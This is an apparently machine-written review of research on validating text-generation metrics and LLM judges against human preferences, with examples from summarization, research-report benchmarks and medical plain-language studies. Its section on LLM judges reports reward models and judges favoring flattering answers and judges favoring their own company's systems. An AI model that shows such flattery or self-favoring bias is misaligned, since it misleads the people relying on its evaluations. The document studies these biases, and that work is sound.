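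With the number of citations held constant, answers that cited technical sites, blogs or social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The researchers read some of the losing answers and found that the cited Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or too old for questions about recent events. At least some users seem to have noticed whether a source suited their needs, rather than simply deferring to authority.

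### Do raters check as much as the task deserves?

A more charitable explanation is that raters value clear writing for good reasons and check facts only as carefully as the task justifies. Someone who votes on a free website gains nothing from ten minutes of research, and an error in a product description may not matter much. Refusals lowered ratings the most in the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, and a heavy penalty makes sense because a refusal gives the user nothing.

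Several results fit this account. In *Search Arena*, length was associated with votes less than half as strongly for simple factual questions as for all questions together (0.156 against 0.334), so users don't weigh length the same way for every kind of question. In the first Hosking experiment, overall scores followed errors more closely when raters had just checked for errors. People can evidently give errors more weight when the task directs their attention to them.

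Confidence can also be a sensible clue to accuracy. In conversation, a person who says "I'm not sure" often does know less. Steyvers and colleagues found that people became much less confident in an answer when the model expressed doubt. They then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in those cases. But when a model's tone is unrelated to its accuracy, it can mislead raters, who cannot tell from the text that the two are unrelated.

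The charitable account fits less well with the results from the raters who checked for errors in the second Hosking experiment. Their whole task was to find faults, and the instructions told them to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. They still reported errors in only 2.2% of the assertive texts. They may have had too little time to check. They received £0.60 a pair, which at more than £13 an hour allows less than three minutes to read two texts and answer seven questions about each. They could not have looked up many claims in that time. Limited effort can explain why they missed errors in general, but they missed far more when the text sounded confident. Tone seems to have influenced which claims they doubted enough to check.

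If effort is the main obstacle, people who already know the facts should do better, because they don't have to look them up. The evidence on this is thin. Hosking and colleagues cite a study in which people usually preferred human answers to programming questions but chose ChatGPT's 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed the preference for ChatGPT's answers to their wordy, chatty style. Doctors who rated notes of their own consultations gave top marks to incomplete ones, but expert-written notes had similar gaps. In *Search Arena*, three experts agreed with the original voters on 68% of a sample of 100 comparisons, leaving out ties. This shows that the votes weren't random, but not that either group had checked the facts.

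A direct test would give raters matched pairs in which one text has a known error or omission, and vary both the tone and the reward for finding the flaw. If better pay and more time removed the effect of tone, that would strongly support the charitable view that raters spend their effort sensibly. Hosking and colleagues expect trained and well-paid raters to reduce the problem, but they didn't test this. Even if raters do spend their effort sensibly, their votes are weak evidence about facts they neither knew nor checked.

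## What happens when preferences are used to validate a metric

*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026), a study of metrics for personalized writing style, notes that researchers still usually judge a metric by its correlation with human ratings. But if headings, length or tone partly influence those ratings, tracking these features can raise a metric's correlation, and counting facts correctly can lower it.

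### How researchers calculate agreement

Once a metric and human raters have scored the same texts, a formula turns the two sets of scores into one number. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a paper on machine translation, calls this formula a meta-metric. Researchers apply it to each candidate metric and recommend the one with the highest result. The formula uses only the metric's scores and the human scores, so the result can't show why the two agree.

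When raters choose between two texts, the simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs in which the metric scores the preferred text higher. For rankings, researchers often use Kendall's tau. They take every pair of items and check whether the metric and the raters put the two in the same order (concordant) or in opposite orders (discordant).

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs

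Four systems make six pairs. If the metric's ranking differs from the raters' on one pair, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties. Pearson's correlation also runs from −1 to 1, but it uses the sizes of the differences between scores as well as their order.

Researchers can apply these formulas before or after averaging the scores. Liu and colleagues get an instance-level figure by calculating the correlation across systems for each article and then averaging the results. They get a system-level figure by averaging each system's scores over all the articles and then calculating a single correlation from those averages. System-level figures are often higher because averaging reduces noise, but they rest on few data points. A study of three systems has only three pairs to compare, even if each system answered a thousand questions.

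The metric that comes out best can also depend on the test collection. In studies that Oliva and colleagues review, ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, was the weakest version of ROUGE on one set of news summaries and the strongest on a different dataset. ROUGE-3, which counts shared three-word sequences, did well on summaries of scientific articles. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows that the ranking of LLM judges by agreement also changes across three widely used benchmarks.

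### How a perfect metric can lose

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers and must pick a winner each time, and a metric correctly counts the needed facts in every answer. In 40 pairs the answers have equal coverage, so the metric has no basis for a choice. If it picks at random, it will match the raters in about 20 of them. In the other 60 pairs one answer has higher coverage, and the raters choose that answer 45 times. The metric therefore agrees with the raters in only about 65 of 100 pairs, even though all its counts are correct.

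If *e* is the share of pairs with equal coverage, and *f* is how often raters choose the more complete answer in the remaining pairs, then

agreement = e ÷ 2 + (1 − e) × f

In this example, the metric's score is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.75, or 65%. Even if the raters had always chosen the more complete answer when there was one, the metric would have scored 80%. If the researchers let the metric declare ties and counted each tie as a miss, it would score 45%.

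Another metric, which only counts headings, might match the raters in 32 of the 40 pairs with equal coverage and in 40 of the other 60. It would score 72% and win the comparison, because it has 12 more matches than the first metric where coverage is equal and only five fewer elsewhere. But it would give a complete answer the same score as a page with the same headings and no text under them.

The same thing can happen with correlations. Suppose each text's preference score depends on its coverage and presentation as follows:

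preference = 0.4 × coverage + 0.6 × presentation + noise

All three scores are standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Coverage and presentation correlate at 0.2, since better writers tend to do somewhat better on both. The noise is unrelated to either.

The correlation between two standardized variables is the average of their product. To find the correlation between coverage and preference, multiply the right-hand side of the formula by coverage and take the average. Coverage times itself averages 1, coverage times presentation averages 0.2, and coverage times noise averages 0. Doing the same with presentation gives the other figure:

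perfect coverage metric: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

presentation-only metric: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.68

If raters give coverage weight *a* and presentation weight *b*, and the two qualities have correlation *r*, the coverage metric scores a + br and the presentation metric scores b + ar. The difference is (b − a)(1 − r), so the presentation metric scores higher whenever raters give presentation more weight and the two qualities aren't perfectly correlated.

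The weights in this example are invented, and raters may well care more about coverage. But that doesn't fully solve the problem, because most real metrics respond to both qualities. If a metric's errors are unrelated to the noise in the ratings, then

agreement with preference = a × (correlation with coverage) + b × (correlation with presentation)

If the weights are reversed, so that coverage counts for 0.6 and presentation for 0.4, the perfect coverage metric scores 0.68. A less accurate metric that has a correlation of 0.9 with coverage and 0.5 with presentation scores higher, at 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. In general, the worse measure of coverage scores higher if its advantage on presentation, multiplied by *b*, exceeds its disadvantage on coverage, multiplied by *a*.

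Translation researchers can catch such failures by including deliberately limited "sentinel" metrics in the comparison, such as one that scores a translation without using the original text. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses these to test validation methods, since a sound method should rank them low. The presentation-only metric is a sentinel, and with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, validation against preference would rank it above a perfect count of facts.

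### Ratings and fact counts for the same news summaries

Something close to this happened in RoSE, the summarization benchmark for which Liu and colleagues developed their Atomic Content Units. Twelve systems summarized the same 100 news articles, and crowdworkers judged the summaries in several ways. In one task, the raters saw only the summaries and scored each from 1 to 5, imagining that it summarized a longer article. In another, they also saw the article and scored how well each summary captured the article's key points.

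The table shows the Pearson correlations between the systems' average scores. Coverage here is the normalized score, which shrinks when a summary is longer than the reference.

| | Ratings without the article | Ratings with the article | Normalized coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings with the article | 0.93 | – | −0.09 |
| Normalized coverage | 0.05 | −0.09 | – |
| Summary length | 0.83 | 0.88 | −0.30 |

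Giving raters the article hardly changed how the systems compared. With or without the article, ratings rose with length and had no clear relation to normalized coverage. Among four raters examined more closely, a rater's scores without the article predicted the same rater's scores with the article (0.40) better than other raters' scores with the article did (0.19). Liu and colleagues suspect that general preferences, unrelated to the article, influenced the ratings.

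They then validated 50 automatic metrics and variants against each set of human judgments. These are some of the results, as system-level Kendall's tau:

| Metric | Ratings with the article | Normalized coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.73 | −0.18 |
| ROUGE-1, recall only | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| QAEval (answers questions from the summary) | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore (compares meanings as vectors) | −0.18 | 0.49 |
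| ROUGE-1, standard | −0.21 | 0.64 |

A researcher who picked the metric that agreed most with the article-based ratings would have chosen word count over standard ROUGE-1, which was among the better metrics when judged against normalized coverage. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) raises a related concern about trained metrics that score summaries and dialogue without a reference text. These metrics may partly rely on features that happen to accompany good ratings, which would make them unreliable on other texts.

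The length adjustment explains part of the contrast in RoSE. Without it, longer summaries contained more of the listed facts. In the published averages for the 12 systems, the system with longer summaries also had higher raw coverage in 54 of 66 pairs, a tau of 0.64. The Pearson correlation between length and raw coverage, calculated from the same averages, is 0.76. The article-based ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with length. If the averages hold for the 100 rated articles, these two correlations imply that the ratings and raw coverage had a correlation of at least about 0.35.

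Raters may therefore have rewarded additional facts, which the adjustment then discounted. The results for the two versions of ROUGE-1 fit this explanation. Standard ROUGE-1, which penalizes words that don't appear in the reference, correlated negatively with the ratings, while the recall version, which has no such penalty, had a strong positive correlation.

A smaller comparison between two language models avoids the length problem, because summaries by GPT-3 and an older model, BART, both averaged 69.5 words. GPT-3's contained 27% of the listed facts and BART's contained 37%, but raters who had the article gave GPT-3 the higher score, 3.76 to 3.52. The fact list might explain this result, because it came from a single reference summary per article, and the raters gave those reference summaries the lowest score of all, 2.94. They may have thought GPT-3 had picked better facts.

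There are also only 12 systems. If we treat them as a random sample, the correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.63 to 0.51. Most of the systems date from 2019 to 2022, and they are much weaker than current ones. The figures are good evidence that the choice of human judgments can reverse a ranking of metrics, but they don't show how much weight raters give to content.

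### Experts and a benchmark for research reports

Hwang and colleagues ran a similar test in March 2026 with newer systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports. They validated ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. An LLM judge gives each report one score for coverage of a list of necessary points, one for the share of paragraphs that address the question, and two for whether the citations support the claims. The overall score is the average of the four.

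Five experts, four of them with doctorates, ranked reports from six systems in groups of three. Ranking each group took 45 to 50 minutes. The researchers had converted all the reports to the same format to limit the influence of style. Two experts judged each of the 600 pairs that these rankings produced, with ties allowed.

The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs, and the benchmark matched their choices on 51.6%. If the three possible outcomes were equally common, random choices would agree about a third of the time. The benchmark predicted an expert's choice nearly as well as a second expert did, though neither predicted it very well.

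The experts' agreement rate of 55.0% depends heavily on how ties are counted. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner. They report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases earn half credit, but that can't be right as described, because half credit for all the remaining pairs would raise agreement to only 77.5%. The 82.9% is consistent with full credit, which would mean that the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

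Agreement was higher for systems (tau-b of 0.40) than for single reports (0.25). On pairs where the experts agreed, these values rose to 0.60 and 0.36.

One system, Elicit, caused much of the disagreement. The benchmark ranked it second, while the experts ranked it fifth. System-level agreement rose from 0.40 to 0.70 when Elicit was excluded. Hwang and colleagues suspect that their reformatting may have hurt Elicit's reports by departing from the intended layout. A common format removes differences in style between systems, but it can suit some reports better than others.

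The researchers also had experts judge each quality separately. The experts judged 60 pairs in a round where they chose questions in or near their field, and 75 in a round where they wrote questions about their own research. The table shows how often each benchmark score agreed with an expert's overall preference and with the same expert's judgment of the quality that score measures. In each cell, the first figure is for questions the experts chose and the second is for questions they wrote.

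| Benchmark score | Agreement with overall preference | Agreement with the judgment of that quality |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of necessary points | 25.0% / 25.3% | 58.3% / 60.0% |
| Relevance of paragraphs | 31.7% / 22.7% | 43.3% / 54.7% |
| Claims supported by their citations | 43.3% / 49.3% | 63.3% / 53.3% |
| Citations that support their claims | 53.3% / 49.3% | 50.0% / 50.7% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% / 57.3% | 66.7% / 58.7% |

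The coverage score agreed with the experts' judgments of coverage in about 60% of pairs, but it looks useless when measured against overall preference on the same reports. With 60 pairs, the margin of error is roughly 12 points, so the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. A developer who validated the score only against preferences might have discarded it.

Preference and coverage can differ for reasons other than presentation. The reports shared a format, but the experts had substantive reasons besides coverage to prefer one, such as better citations. The experts also valued different things. One expert's rankings followed their own judgments of relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended much more on whether the citations supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suitable for checking a benchmark's ranking of systems,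 but that testing an individual metric requires human judgments of the quality it measures.

Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues compared only the two best systems, the benchmark agreed with the experts on 43.4% of pairs. The same benchmark agreed with them on 83.7% of pairs in the much easier comparison between the best system and the worst.

In translation and summarization, metrics can agree less with human judgments when the systems being compared are close in quality. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) discusses results from an annual translation contest in which leading metrics had correlations as high as 0.9 with human judgments across many systems, but some correlations were negative among the four best systems. In RoSE, Liu and colleagues sorted pairs of systems by how much they differed in raw coverage. Tau between ROUGE-1 recall and coverage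 was only 0.09 in the closest sixth of pairs, and it reached 1.00 once the differences were larger.

Published agreement figures are hard to compare. Hwang and colleagues list 12 research-report benchmarks that their developers checked against human judgments. Six of these checks used overall preferences. Five of the six report percentage agreement, ranging from 50% to 75%, but the studies compared between three and six systems of varying quality. A higher figure may mean a better benchmark or just a set of systems that were easier to tell apart. For two of the six, the developers collected no separate judgments of individual qualities, so a reader can't tell which of the benchmark's scores were responsible for the agreement.

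### How LLM judges inherit the mixture

Developers can choose an LLM judge for its agreement with human preferences, adjust its criteria to increase that agreement, or train it directly on those preferences. All three methods reward agreement with the raters, whatever mixture of content and presentation influenced them.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the adjustment. A language model proposes criteria for a task, and the program adds promising candidates from a bank of 48 existing metrics. A regression then weights the candidates so that their combined score follows the human ratings as closely as possible. With one of the two language models tested, the combined scores had a tau of 0.15 to 0.38 with human ratings on five tasks, higher than any of the alternatives.

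If raters give presentation more weight than coverage, as in the calculation above, this regression will too. The method lets developers see the weights and notice if length or formatting dominates. Ryan and colleagues also distinguish criterion validity, which is agreement with a reference such as human ratings, from construct validity, which is whether a metric captures the quality it is meant to measure. They test construct validity separately by checking that scores fall when a text gets worse and stay stable when only its wording or order changes.

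Choosing among existing judges carries a similar risk. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges compare answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine systems. The judges' rankings of the systems agreed with the voters' ranking to very different degrees:

| Judge | Tau with the voters' ranking |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 |
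| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning turned off | 0.17 |

A developer who followed these figures would choose one of the two small, cheap models at the top over the larger Claude models. That would be sensible for predicting votes, but it could be a mistake if the developer wanted the most complete or accurate answers. Han and Kim suggest that the larger models may give correctness more weight than casual voters do, but they can't test this with their data.

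Another possible reason is that judges favor models from their own company. Compared with the voters, Opus and Sonnet favored Anthropic's systems, which the voters had ranked in the last three places. Flash-Lite favored Google's systems at least as strongly, but the voters had already ranked those first and fourth, so this may have reduced its agreement with them less. A judge can therefore score well partly because its biases happen to match the voters' ranking.

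*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that three of the four judges it examined favored longer answers and one did not. It warns that a single agreement figure can hide such differences.

Training on human preferences can pass on the effects of presentation. Developers train chatbots using reward models, which learn from human choices to score answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of two answers used list formatting, human annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to change one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of these pairs.

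When people judged the controlled pairs, they preferred the structured versions about as often as the reward models did, so the models' strong preference does not show that training amplified a moderate human one. In the original data, an answer with a list might lose because it was wrong or incomplete, but the controlled pairs differed in little besides structure. The researchers also took the majority of three human judgments, which makes preferences look stronger. If each person independently chose the list 75% of the time, the majority would choose it 84% of the time.

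For other features, the models went beyond human preferences. LLM judges chose the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs testing technical jargon and more than half of those testing vague claims. Across all five features in the study, the amount of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues think the models learned to treat these features as shortcuts because they were sometimes more common in the answers that annotators had chosen. Further training on counterexamples reduced the problem but did not remove it.

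The human judgments covered only 100 pairs per feature, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The pattern is still plausible because a model can detect a list or a technical term more easily than a missing fact. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for spoken conversation with AI systems, also found that LLM judges favored longer responses more than people did (17.3% versus 12.9% on its measure of length bias). An LLM judge may therefore exaggerate some of the raters' preferences as well as copy them.

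### When averaging over many texts helps

Defenders of preference-based validation can reply that single votes are noisy and should be used only in aggregate. Over thousands of texts, one rater's dislike of a heading should cancel out another's liking for it, leaving the real differences between systems. The higher system-level agreement that Hwang and colleagues found supports this.

Averaging over many votes cancels the effect of presentation when presentation varies independently of the system. Suppose two systems have equal coverage, and each uses headings in a random half of its answers. Headings will help each system about equally often, so the votes will approach an even split as their number grows.

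If system A always uses headings and system B never does, as in the earlier example where A won 75% of votes, A has the same advantage in every vote. The margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points with 100 votes and less than one point with 10,000. The extra votes make the estimate of A's advantage more precise, but they don't separate the effect of headings from the effect of coverage. A perfect coverage metric would give the systems equal scores, so its system-level result would differ from the voters' however many votes they cast.

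Real systems often write in a consistent style. The system that raters preferred in the first batch at TREC 2026 produced the easier report to read every time, so if readability helped it, averaging over topics could not have removed the effect. Soumik warns that LLM judges' preference for Markdown could similarly disadvantage models that use less of it.

In RoSE, the correlation between length and the article-based ratings rose from 0.55 for summaries of the same article to 0.88 after averaging by system. The correlation between those ratings and normalized coverage stayed near zero, at 0.08 before averaging and −0.09 after. Some systems regularly wrote longer summaries, so averaging removed the noise and left the difference in length.

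Collecting more verdicts from an LLM judge also helps only if its errors cancel out. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of systems in which voters had favored one system by a clear margin, and repeatedly drew samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably picked the voters' favorite in 22 of the 23 pairs. At the largest sample sizes available, Sonnet still failed to do so in six pairs, Opus in eight and GPT-6 Luna in 16. In those pairs, the judge's verdicts either tended to favor the other system or were too evenly split for a sample of that size to identify the voters' favorite reliably.

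A judge can make many mistakes and still rank systems correctly if it treats every system alike. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that equal treatment is enough when the judge gives only two scores, such as pass and fail, but not when there are three or more. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, whichever system wrote them. A system with 60% good answers gets a pass rate of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%. A system with 50% good answers gets 60%, so the judge ranks the two correctly.

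If the weaker system's confident layout leads the judge to pass 50% of its bad answers instead of 30%, its pass rate rises to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, and it overtakes the better system. Testing more answers would reduce the sampling error but leave the ranking wrong.

Ordinary validation can miss this kind of error, because a metric can correlate highly with human ratings across many systems and still be badly wrong about one of them. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) proposes a direct check for machine translation. The check converts a metric's scores to the human rating scale and measures how far the metric overrates or underrates each system. The gap between the most overrated and most underrated systems shows how much the metric's error varies between systems. This can reveal where a metric and human raters disagree about a system, but if the same layout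 raises both the metric's scores and the raters' scores, the two will match and the check will find nothing wrong.

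## Whether the preferred text serves its readers better

A vote for clear presentation may get in the way of measuring coverage, but that doesn't make it a mistake. People read to find something out, and a fact that they skip or misunderstand does them no good. What matters to someone buying a used electric car is how many facts they take away:

facts taken away = needed facts in the text × share of them that the reader finds and understands

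Suppose the dense answer contains all ten facts, but a typical buyer takes in only six. A shorter version with headings leaves out two facts, and the buyer takes in seven of the remaining eight. The dense answer covers 100% of the facts and the shorter one 80%, but the buyer learns more from the shorter one, so a rater who votes for it has chosen well.

Reading also takes time. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had British general practitioners (GPs) read simulated patient records that each covered ten visits. The median reading time was 7 minutes 8 seconds, which is most of a standard 10-minute GP appointment.

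If people prefer readable texts because those texts serve them better, they should understand more, decide better or work faster with the texts they prefer. Researchers can test this by measuring these outcomes as well as preference.

### Facts that readers miss

Readers miss many facts that are on the page. In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) gave 48 standardized patients (people who train to play patients in medical teaching) a hospital discharge letter and GPT-4's plain-language version of it. The participants read the two letters in random order and answered open questions about each, with the letter still available on the screen.

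For each of three diseases, doctors listed 24 points that a patient needs to know to stay safe, such as changes in medication. GPT-4 dropped five of the 72 points, and the researchers excluded those from the comparison. Participants missed 34.8% of the remaining points with the standard letter and 24.3% with the plain one. The gain was largest for medication, where the share of points participants stated in full rose from 50.8% to 66.9%. It was much smaller for lifestyle advice.

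These letters are close to a matched pair, although the plain versions may also have contained explanations that the originals lacked. Excluding the five dropped points favors the plain letters, but participants still did better with them when those points are counted. With the plain letters, participants stated about 51 of the 72 points at least in part. With the standard letters, they stated about 44 of the 67 shared points, so they would have reached only about 49 even if everyone had stated all five of the others. Readers therefore got more of the needed information from the letters with lower coverage, as in the used-car example. However, this count weights every point equally, and one dropped warning could matter more than several points gained elsewhere.

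### Rated and tested understanding

Holderried and colleagues tested what people had understood, but many studies of plain-language medical texts only ask patients how well they think they understood. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, Anand, Ghersin and colleagues (2025) showed 61 patients an original scan report and a plain version by GPT-4o, without revealing which was which. On a five-point scale, patients rated the plain version 1.19 points easier to understand for a simple case and 1.60 points easier for a complex one. They trusted the two versions about equally.

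Clinicians separately checked 250 of these plain versions and found hallucinations in 11.6%. Most were errors in the clock-face positions that describe where a fistula lies. Clinicians had reviewed the versions that patients rated, so the equal trust doesn't mean that patients overlooked errors. But a patient can find a report easy to understand and still be misinformed if it gives the wrong location.

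Patients seem to prefer reports they feel they understand. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (2026), 314 patients compared reports simplified by ChatGPT with reports simplified by radiologists, and preferred ChatGPT's in 63.3% of 2,965 evaluations. The strongest predictor of their choice was how comprehensible they found each report. Comprehensibility is a sensible reason to prefer a report, but the study didn't test whether patients had understood what they read.

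When researchers test understanding, the gains from plain language range from slight to substantial. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, randomly gave 803 people online either a brain scan report or an AI-simplified version, then quizzed them. Scores averaged 5.61 out of 7 with the original and 5.78 with the simplified version, a statistically significant difference of about a sixth of a question. Most participants had a university degree, and those who read the original already averaged 80%, so there was little room for improvement. Participants earned only $0.25 each, and some may have hurried.

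*A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect. Each of 553 participants read four hospital discharge notes, two in the original and two in plain language. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* (2026), plain language raised scores by 1.2 points on a four-question multiple-choice test. Participants also rated their own understanding higher, in line with their scores. People who reported little health knowledge gained the most. However, nearly half of those who enrolled didn't finish, and the dropouts tended to have less education.

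In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026), the median comprehension score among 341 adults who took part online was 4 with a plain AI-written letter and 2 with a traditional one. Prior knowledge may also explain why the gap was smaller among 791 medical and nursing students, whose median scores were 4 and 3.

These experiments mostly compare plain language with text for specialists, where the difference in readability is large. Ratings are less informative when both texts are readable. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts for the public with six GPT-4 summaries of each abstract, written under different instructions. The 150 crowdworkers rated the human and GPT-4 summaries similarly for simplicity,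 coherence and other qualities, but answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. Standard readability formulas scored GPT-4's summaries as easier to read, contrary to the comprehension results.

Higher ratings did go with somewhat better comprehension. When a crowdworker rated a summary one standard deviation higher on any of five qualities, their accuracy on the questions was about four or five percentage points higher. Guo and colleagues also tested ten automatic metrics, including ROUGE and BLEU. Only QAEval, the question-answering metric, had a statistically significant link to readers' comprehension.

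It is unclear why the human-written summaries worked better. GPT-4 may have left out the answers to some questions, in which case the cause was coverage, not presentation. The comparison between human and GPT-4 summaries also used all 1,346 complete responses from crowdworkers, although only 459 passed the researchers' stricter checks on attention and working time.

### Summaries for doctors

A doctor preparing for an appointment may value brevity more than a patient does. Shemtob and colleagues compared GPT-4 with seven GPs at summarizing 70 simulated records, which the GPs had written for the study. GPT-4 and one of the GPs each summarized every record in about 100 words. Three other GPs rated both summaries without being told who had written them.

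The raters judged GPT-4's summaries less likely than the GPs' to omit important information, and more often agreed that they understood them. But they agreed that the summary contained nothing superfluous in only 40.5% of ratings for GPT-4, compared with 91.9% for the GPs. Overall, they scored the GPs' summaries slightly higher, at 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00.

The raters thus gave the higher score to the summaries they thought omitted more. Choosing brevity over coverage could be reasonable, but at a reading speed of 240 words a minute, removing a third of a 100-word summary would save only about eight seconds. Superfluous details might do more harm by distracting from the important ones. The ratings can't settle this, because nobody used the summaries to treat a patient or answer a question. The raters also guessed correctly about 90% of the time whether a GP or GPT-4 had written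 a summary. All of them were co-authors of the study who had written summaries themselves, so a preference for the way GPs write could account for the 0.39-point gap.

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked eight physicians to answer 19 questions about the medical history of each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients the physicians had only the hospital's records, and for others they also had an AI-written summary. All eight said they would be likely to use such summaries in practice, and seven said the summaries would save them time.

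The physicians took 9.45 minutes on average with the summary and 10.30 minutes without it, but this 51-second difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Their accuracy was 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it, which was also not a significant difference.

The physicians may still have been right that the summary saved time. There were only about 30 sessions of each kind, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about one minute to a saving of almost three. Physicians who relied on the summary for more questions finished faster, but they may have relied on it most when the answers were easy to find. At least in this experiment, the physicians were much surer of the benefit than the measurements justify.

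In an older experiment, Scott, Hallett and Fettiplace (*Data-to-text summarisation of patient records*, 2013) asked 21 doctors and final-year medical students ten questions about each of two cancer patients. Participants had the original hospital documents for one patient and only computer-generated summaries for the other. They answered 80% of the questions correctly with the summaries and 75% with the documents, but the difference was not significant. The summaries did cut the time they needed by just over half, which was highly significant. Most participants also said the summaries were very useful, which matched their performance.

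The results may differ because the physicians in the 2025 experiment could go back to the full records, and checking them may have used up the time the summaries saved. In the 2013 experiment, participants with the summaries had nothing else to check. The ten questions also covered standard facts about cancer treatment, such as the first chemotherapy drugs, which a good summary would probably include. The experiment therefore doesn't show how clinicians would manage if they needed a less common fact that the summary left out.

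### Preferring the less useful version

People sometimes prefer a format that serves them less well. In *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) tested 40 doctors and nurses from neonatal intensive care. For each case, they saw about 40 minutes of data from a baby's monitors and chose the actions they thought appropriate from a list of 18. Half the cases appeared as graphs and half as descriptions written by two experts. Participants chose more of the appropriate actions with the text and took no longer, yet most said they preferred the graphs.

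Neonatal staff may have preferred the graphs because they were used to seeing such data that way. The text had an advantage in content. Van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008) repeated the experiment in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* and explain that the experts left out false readings, such as the sudden drop when a probe falls off the baby. The graphs contained more data, but staff had to work out which of it mattered.

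The repeat involved 35 staff and 24 new cases, and added a third format, computer-generated text. Each score was the share of the appropriate actions that a participant chose minus the share of the inappropriate ones. Someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13 = 0.35. Scores averaged 0.39 for the experts' text, 0.34 for the computer's text and 0.33 for graphs. Only the experts' text was significantly better than the graphs, so its advantage came from what the experts selected and how they wrote it, not from the text format itself.

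The experts who wrote the descriptions for the repeat experiment also decided which actions counted as appropriate, so their wording may have hinted at the answers. The researchers didn't formally ask its participants which format they preferred, so only the 2005 experiment provides evidence that staff preferred the less useful format.

Graphs can also be the better choice. In *The design and evaluation of a graphical display for laboratory data*, 12 physicians reviewed laboratory results from four children in intensive care. They took 3.6 minutes with small graphs and 4.4 minutes with a conventional table. The best format depends on the task, so a general rule about formats can't replace testing one in use.

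Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, compared preference and performance on a much larger scale. They had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions. The 126 users said which of the two plans would help them more, then received one at random and tried to answer the question with it. The researchers combined accuracy and speed into one measure of each plan's helpfulness, adjusted for differences in users' skill.

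Users preferred the more helpful plan for 52.0% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to prefer plans with fewer steps, which helped with trivia but not with mathematics. For one question about a basketball player's scores, most users preferred a plan that began by adding up all the points, a familiar approach. Only 30% of the users who followed it got the answer right, while everyone who followed the other plan did.

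Agreement this close to 50% probably understates how well users chose. Only about seven people followed each plan, so the researchers must sometimes have labeled the wrong plan as more helpful. Balepur and colleagues assigned the plans at random, so they could also compare users who got the plan they had chosen with users who got the other one, without relying on those labels. The two groups were about equally accurate and fast. Either users couldn't tell which plan would help them, or the plans in most pairs were too similar for the choice to matter much.

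Users chose between the plans before trying either, much as visitors to Chatbot Arena usually vote before acting on an answer. Some flaws appeared only when users followed a plan. For example, one plan led a user to type a search that returned an irrelevant page. Users might have chosen better after trying both plans.

### What a vote leaves out

Presentation improves a text's quality when it helps readers find, understand or use the facts, but not when it only makes the text look more complete or trustworthy. A metric that counts only facts doesn't measure this benefit. The two effects can be hard to tell apart. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations*, about 62% of readers preferred the machine-written articles for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness. The researchers suspect that the clear structure gave an impression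 of completeness. It may also have helped people understand the articles, but the study didn't test that.

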